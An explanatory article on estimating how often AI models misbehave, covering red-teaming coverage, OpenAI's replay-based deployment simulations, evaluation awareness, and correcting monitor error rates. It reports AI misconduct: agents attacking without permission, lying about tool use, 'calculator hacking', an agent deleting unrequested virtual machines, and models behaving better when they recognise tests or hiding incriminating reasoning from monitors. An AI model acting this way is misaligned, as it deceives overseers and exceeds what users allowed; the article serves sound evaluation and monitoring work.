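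The method depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures. If the predictor underestimates the chance of failure from some kinds of starting conditions, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues found similar under-coverage in language models. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing required. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent, although it could still fall. The agent may have learned to handle those particular cases while keeping the underlying fault. Developers who retest a model only on known attacks could miss remaining faults in the same way.

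Later studies, such as those by Angell and colleagues and by Wu and Hilton, applied reweighting to the randomness in a language model's replies or to random strings of input. Neither method gives the probability of a situation a red-teamer has made up. Uesato and colleagues limited their search to starting conditions the agent could meet in its normal environment, with known probabilities. A red team's scenario may be one that users create every day or one that will never occur. Uesato and colleagues' approach would suit a developer with stored conversations, who could use an older model's failures to choose which conversations to replay, and then reweight the results.

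### How much a search has missed

How often each kind of failure turned up gives some indication of how many kinds a red team missed, but the total number of failures does not. If many kinds turned up only once, there are probably others the team hasn't found. If nearly every kind turned up many times, more searching of the same sort will probably find little new.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this:

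chance that the next episode shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of episodes)

Suppose a red team runs 400 episodes, each showing at most one type of failure, and sees 12 types exactly once. The estimated chance that the next episode will show a new type is 12/400, or 3%. This is because an episode picked at random from the 400 has a 12 in 400 chance of showing a type that appears in none of the other 399, and the next episode should be in nearly the same position. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 types, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.5% and 5%.

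The 3% could come from one undiscovered type that appears in 3% of episodes or from 3,000 types that each appear in one episode in 100,000, so it doesn't show how many types remain. It also doesn't measure severity, and it depends on how the team sorts failures into types. Counting every variant as a separate type increases the number of types seen once, which raises the estimate.

Above all, the estimate applies only to more episodes from the same search method. A team that works only in English can bring it close to zero without finding any of the failures that occur in other languages. The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent, but good red-teamers follow up on whatever worked. If they spend their last 200 episodes on variations of one known failure, the estimate will fall by about half even if they learn nothing about other failures.

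Marcel Böhme and others have used the estimate in fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program. It helps testers judge whether more testing is likely to reveal anything new. Automated red-teaming is similar enough for the same calculation to apply, provided that evaluators publish how often they saw each type as well as the total.

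A second team working separately can show more about what the first team's method misses. If one team finds 30 types of failure and another finds 20, with 12 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher if both teams tend to find the easy failures and miss the same difficult ones. AISI says that how to detect failures not seen in earlier models is an urgent and open question.

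### When one failure is enough

The missing factor matters less for some decisions. If even one failure would be intolerable, as with usable instructions for a biological weapon, showing that it can happen is reason to fix the model or restrict access.

Attackers can also recreate a situation at will, so against them, how often the model fails in that situation matters more than how common the situation is. A red team can measure that failure rate directly.

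Red-teaming also shows how a failure unfolds, which helps developers decide what to change. In AISI's transcripts, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and sometimes took an automated reply as approval. Help Net Security adds that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An operator could immediately change the automated reply to refuse permission, even without knowing how often models mistake it for approval.

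The evidence can also arrive quickly enough to affect a release. AISI discovered the July incident on 28 July, and OpenAI published the results of the institute's Astra test on 3 September, the day the tested model launched. Evaluators had based the test on failures seen in earlier models and run it before the release.

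## Replaying real conversations with a model before release

Red-teaming doesn't show how common the tested situations are in real use. A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can estimate this from its stored conversations, which contain each kind of situation about as often as users create it. Williams and colleagues gave such conversations to newer models, counted the failures in the new replies, and compared the counts with real use. They call the method deployment simulation.

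### How the simulation works

The method has five steps. Researchers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. If a user asked about a tax form, got an answer and then asked about late fees, the new model reads both questions and the old model's answer, and replies about the fees. Williams and colleagues regenerated only that reply, because simulating longer exchanges did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments.

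After an automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers freeze the judge's instructions for each kind on their list. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies the judge flags. If it flags 20 of 200,000 replies as harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

Finally, after release, the researchers run the same judge, with the same instructions, on the new model's real conversations. They check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecasts were.

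This step turns a safety evaluation into a forecast that someone can check. If a developer forecasts 10 harassing replies per 100,000 and the real rate is 40, it can quickly find out that the forecast was wrong, whereas no later event could disprove a report that its model handled 97% of difficult prompts safely. For GPT-5.4, the measurement of the real rate covered days 7 to 21 after release.

Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal the judge's mistakes, because both measurements use the same judge. If the judge misses half of all harassing replies, it will probably do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate.

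### How good the forecasts were

Of the roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge.

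Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. The second uses OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. To convert scores on this test into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The hard prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

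Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the nine shared categories. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7. In three of the hard prompts' six misses, the test showed no change because every model passed every extremism prompt. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

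The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a crude forecast also correlates well, because the categories differ greatly in frequency and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

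The table shows six of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

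A developer would have learned a lot from the forecast that lying about tools would triple. But the developer would have done better to assume no change for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

### The test that the simulation failed

Before they looked at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. The results did not support it (p = 0.66, where p is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation were no better). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome:

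loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the real rate. The simulation had a lower loss than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. Relative to assuming no change, the forecast for fabricated facts, which was too low by a factor of 2.5, increased the simulation's average loss more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average loss, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

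Williams and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the many rates that hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, since a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI's announcement gives the comparison only for the categories with large changes. A developer can't select those categories before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

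The timing also weakens the results. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Later they found two mistakes in the figures for the simple forecasts. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better by comparison. The table gives p for each version.

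| Version | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the researchers made entirely before release did not clearly beat either hard prompts or the previous model's rates. They published all three versions and say readers should not treat the final comparison with hard prompts as confirmatory. The simulation probably forecasts rates better than hard prompts, which nobody designed for forecasting. It is still unclear whether it forecasts better than the previous model's rates.

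### Why the calculator forecast was wrong

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

An error like this can come from traffic that changed between the two models, or from a test environment that differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers took GPT-5.4's own conversations after release and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the simulation. This gives a third figure, the replayed rate, and

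forecast / real rate = (forecast / replayed rate) × (replayed rate / real rate)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside the simulation, so it measures the effect of the environment. These two effects can cancel out. If a simulation that differs from real use halves a rate and a change in traffic doubles it, the forecast will match the real rate only by luck.

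The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed the problem. This is fairly good news, because a developer can repair its own software but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

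Traffic may still matter more than this one comparison suggests. Rates often varied more from week to week within a single model's life than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its standing instructions contributed to this. The researchers drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

### What the audit could have missed

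Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which is consistent with their registered prediction that none would reach about 0.003%.

The researchers derived that threshold from the sample size by assuming that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and that the audit would always notice a kind that appeared ten times or more. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, or 0.5% for each of the ten. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% appears 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is almost seven times the upper limit that the rule of three would give for an auditor who notices every case.

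The weak point is the assumption that ten cases are always enough for an audit to notice a behaviour. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, but calculator hacking was fairly common. An audit might easily overlook ten subtle cases of manipulation among 700,000 replies.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing each model, it had GPT-5.5 answer conversations from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol answer conversations from GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol simulation pointed to a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in bad responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. The simulation found no new kinds of misalignment and no calculator hacking.

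OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again to measure the environment's error before the new model came out. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to attribute to chance. To reduce the effect of such errors, OpenAI compared the two models' simulated rates with each other instead of with real rates. This works if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, which is less certain when the new model uses its tools differently.

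OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making the forecasts to compare them fairly with the real rates. It says it will make this step a priority for future models. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release for which OpenAI had published a score for forecasts made without seeing the outcomes. A developer could avoid this problem by running the old version of its simulation alongside the new one for one release.

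### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will be lower than in real use, however many prompts the test contains.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They used a separate copy of the model to classify whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's own written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others would grade or oversee it. In the table, scheming means covertly working against the developer's or user's wishes.

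| Source of transcripts | Detector labelled as test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The detector usually relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or doing homework. Its near-perfect score shows that the tests contain clues, but not that a model notices them unprompted. The other two measures come closer to showing whether it does, and they vary greatly between tests. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model has a chance to sabotage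 a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of those 6,000. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

There is other evidence that awareness of being tested affects results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. Researchers then weakened the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Side effects of this change may also have influenced the 8% figure, but the increase suggests that the zero was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

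In a separate project, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. OpenAI warns that the rate could also have fallen because the training made the model better at spotting tests. In a later post on models' reasoning about their situation, OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

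A model that recognises a test can behave either better or worse than it would in real use. Alexa Pan's reference list includes a study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. One plausible reason is that a model may treat an obvious test as a puzzle in which nobody can be harmed. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

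Replay largely avoids these clues because the user's words are real. But the similar rates in the table are averages over ordinary traffic, most of which gives a model no reason to wonder about oversight. They don't show that a model would be equally unsuspicious in the few conversations where it could do serious damage.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each depends on files, websites and servers that have since changed. Recreating them exactly is often infeasible, and letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

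Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the results that each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could look up the original run, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. It could also run real commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The original run helps the simulating model reproduce broken connections and similar failures, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave. The original run is less helpful when the new model takes a very different route through the task.

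To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the endings apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates. In July, OpenAI repeated the realism test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The lower figure may be due as much to a better judge as to a worse simulation.

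OpenAI used this method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave inside the company. In the simulation, serious misbehaviour (actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) was more frequent than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them, and may have destroyed unsaved work. The match between the simulation and real use is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast what agents do, although it comes from one company's staff, who use the model at its most persistent settings.

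OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks in which the next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the judge relied on that reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6, some of the drop could come from the judge missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

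### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only developers have their users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method with public ones. They took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people used ChatGPT with older models, and had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in each. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

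The judge used the model's full reasoning for the misalignment categories, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Without it, the average error in those categories went from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some forecasts were far worse than average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

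A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because Petri creates high-stakes situations and WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. It could mean that everyday failures are a good guide to dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out that bias, because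 o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Whom the forecasts represent

The main forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had opted out of sharing data. They also left out Codex and traffic from the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. The measurements after release excluded the same traffic, so they could not show whether the forecasts hold for it. A hospital that uses the model through the API can therefore infer very little from an error of a factor of 1.5 among ordinary chats.

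Old conversations also can't show how people will use a model's new abilities. If a new model is the first that can run a company's accounts unsupervised, no stored conversation will include a user successfully asking a model to do that. The GPT-5-series models were similar enough that this mattered little, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capability. A small trial release would provide some of the missing conversations, but only after the model had started to act on real requests.

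Even for familiar uses, the method is limited in how rare a behaviour it can measure. OpenAI says that in its experiments it couldn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day.

The behaviour that occurs once in 10 million replies is 50 times rarer than this. A developer would have to regenerate 100 million replies to expect ten cases. ChatGPT receives that many messages in about an hour, so there are enough conversations to replay, but generating and judging the replies would take a lot of computation. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 10,000, it would produce about 10,000 false positives alongside the ten real cases. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which samples more heavily from conversations where failures are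 more likely and then corrects the estimate for this.

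## Measuring rare behaviour in live traffic

After release, a developer can study a model's real replies instead of predicting how it will behave. Nobody can read billions of replies, so developers use a monitor, usually a classifier or another language model, to flag those that seem to show a given behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, estimating its prevalence by counting the flags can be wrong by a factor of 100.

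### Why counting alarms misleads

Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations show the behaviour, and that a monitor catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All conversations | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

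Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms (0.9%) are real. A developer who counted every alarm as real would estimate the prevalence at about one in 1,000, when it is one in 100,000.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether the behaviour is becoming more or less common. If the behaviour became twice as common, the monitor would raise about 10,180 alarms, an increase of less than 1%. The number of false alarms would vary by more than that by chance from one set of 10 million conversations to the next. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because users had started discussing a crime in the news, would add 1,000 alarms.

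Social media companies have the same problem. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They treat any sudden rise in the measured rate of rare violations as suspect until people have checked it, because false alarms push that rate up.

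### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a developer knows how often the monitor errs, it can work back from the flag rate to the prevalence. Flags come from true cases that the monitor catches and harmless cases that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

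Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models used as judges. In the example, the flag rate is 0.1009%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.0009%, and dividing by 89.9% gives 0.001%, or 100 cases in 10 million.

The correction works here only because we know the false-positive rate exactly. The table shows what happens when the developer's estimate of that rate is slightly wrong.

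| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated cases |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | about 1,200 |
| 0.099% | about 210 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.101% | below zero |
| 0.11% | below zero |

An error of one part in 100 can double the estimate or wipe it out. Mistakes about sensitivity affect the estimate much less. A developer who believed that the monitor caught 45% of cases when it really caught 90% would estimate 200 cases, only twice the true number.

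Measuring the false-positive rate this precisely is hardly possible. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the monitor flagged ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected estimate anywhere from zero to about 5,900 cases. To get within 50 cases of the truth, they would have to check about 190 million harmless conversations, 19 times as many as there are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes dividing the hand-checked examples between true and harmless cases to get the narrowest range. For rare behaviour, most of the effort has to go into checking harmless cases, and Dobi and colleagues plan their checks accordingly.

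Judges are often checked on far fewer examples than rare behaviour requires. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected prevalence to zero wherever the flag rate was below 3.2%. Checking a judge on 94 harmless examples is adequate for measuring common events, but not for measuring anything that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

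The correction also becomes unstable when the judge flags true cases only slightly more often than harmless ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a developer can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge makes the same mistakes on each. Updating the monitored model can therefore make the correction out of date even if the judge hasn't changed.

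Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case from their company, Lumivate, which makes an agent that takes food and drink orders. They generated 100 test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, and the agent's automated quality check passed all 100. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. When the check flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct, and the check's results are compatible with almost any defect rate.

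The judge, the language model inside the check, had recorded many of these problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check failed none of them. The engineers had set the check to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. The judge could also score only three qualities, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". A developer therefore needs to measure the sensitivity of both the judge and the whole system, from the model's reply to the number on the dashboard. Zhang and colleagues studied one product of their own, so the gap between the judge's notes and the check's results may differ at other companies.

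### Sampling where the score is high

A developer can avoid much of the problem with false positives by having people check the alarms. Reviewing all 10,090 alarms would find the 90 real cases, and reviewing a random sample would give a good estimate of that number. But the other ten real cases raised no alarm, so people also have to review unflagged conversations to find out how many cases were missed.

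Pinterest's method covers both groups in one sample. A classifier gives each item a risk score, and an item's chance of selection is proportional to its score multiplied by the number of times users saw it. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The method weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in importance sampling. The score is used only to select items, and a separate judge decides whether they break the rules.

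In three policy areas, this raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone. The estimate stays correct on average even if the score gets worse. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly outdated score, the average error stayed below 0.3%, but the range of uncertainty grew by 63%. Relying on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

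A simpler version is stratified sampling with two groups, high-scoring conversations and all the others. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations in the earlier example include 80 of the 100 cases, and people label 2,000 conversations from each group without error.

| Group | Conversations | True cases | Labelled | Likely hits | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 16 | 80 | about 50 to 125 |
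| All others | 9.99 million | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 15,000 |

Suppose a monitor gives high scores to 10,000 of 10 million conversations, and reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 from the high-scoring group and 2,000 from the rest. Each hit in the high-scoring sample represents five cases, so 16 hits give an estimate of 80. The low-scoring sample will probably contain no hits, but by the rule of three, the rate in that group could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, which is about 15,000 cases in 9.99 million conversations. Nearly all of the uncertainty is therefore about the low-scoring group. Labelling all 10,000 high-scoring conversations would make the estimate of 80 exact but leave the upper limit of 15,000 unchanged. Reducing that limit to 100 would take about 300,000 labels from the low-scoring group, if none were hits.

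About once in 250 repetitions, the second sample would include one of the 20 remaining cases. That hit would count as 4,995 cases and push the total estimate above 5,000. Labelling mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% labelled the second sample, it would on average flag two harmless conversations and add about 10,000 false cases. People should therefore check every hit from a low-scoring group, which takes little time because there are so few. Pinterest similarly sends the items that most influence a suspicious result to expert reviewers.

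The main gain from measuring prevalence with language models is speed. Pinterest's human reviewers used to measure it monthly or quarterly. Language models now label samples of typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, with results within 24 hours. Under favourable assumptions, this is enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a violation's rate from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare an event the system can track. Reviewers check a random sample of each day's labels, and a new measurement must agree closely enough with the majority view of three people before Pinterest uses it.

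Human labels are imperfect too. Measured against experts' final decisions, a majority vote of three trained reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer. The language models differed more, and in one policy area Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more than the single reviewer while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. Changing the judge could therefore have changed the measured prevalence even if what users saw stayed the same.

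### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates for rare and sensitive kinds of conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users in distress, which OpenAI describes as initial and says could change significantly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for disempowerment, where a conversation could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

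| Source | What the judge looked for | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
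| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% of conversations |

Small percentages can represent many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates from OpenAI's figures that, among 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal intent.

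OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sample size, the exclusions or the judge's error rates. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to be useful will produce false positives, and that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of false alarms also depends on whether OpenAI counts messages or users. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 800 million people send an average of about 22 messages each a week. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and OpenAI counts a user after a single flag. False alarms would then account for about a tenth of the flagged messages but almost a third of the flagged users, because the judge could make a mistake on any of a user's 22 messages.

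More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define these conditions, write better replies or rate the model's answers. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for how often experts agreed on whether a user showed signs of psychosis.

OpenAI's percentages also describe users' states of mind rather than the model's failures. OpenAI gives only relative changes in how often the model handles these conversations badly, such as a 65% fall in undesirable replies to difficult mental health conversations after an update to GPT-5. Williams and colleagues' 2026 rates for GPT-5.4 are more useful in this respect because they measure the model's failures.

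Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.35% of the sample) on scales from none to severe.

The first step lost some true cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, the small model discarded about 12% of those the larger model classified as moderate or severe. It discarded 78% of the test conversations overall, compared with 93% of the main sample, so it may have lost a larger share of the true cases in the main sample.

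To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. All 50 conversations were in English, and the researchers chose many that looked severe. This is reasonable evidence that the model can apply the scales, but not that its rarest rating is reliable. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false severe ratings, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

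The researchers' confidence intervals account only for sampling error. The interval for adopted beliefs runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, but the judge's mistakes could easily move the rate outside it. The researchers say their figures are not high-precision estimates. They also think the rate of adopted beliefs is probably a lower bound, because the judge can count only what users reveal in the same conversation.

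### How automated judges differ

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 language models as judges of coding agents. The researchers took real coding sessions and had another model insert failures, such as exposing a password or deleting files without permission. Each judge scored 2,904 sessions for severity from 1 to 10. The researchers told the judge what kind of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe they meant it to be.

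Two of the sessions show how much the choice of judge matters. In one, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production process, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Changing live data | Saving a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
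| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

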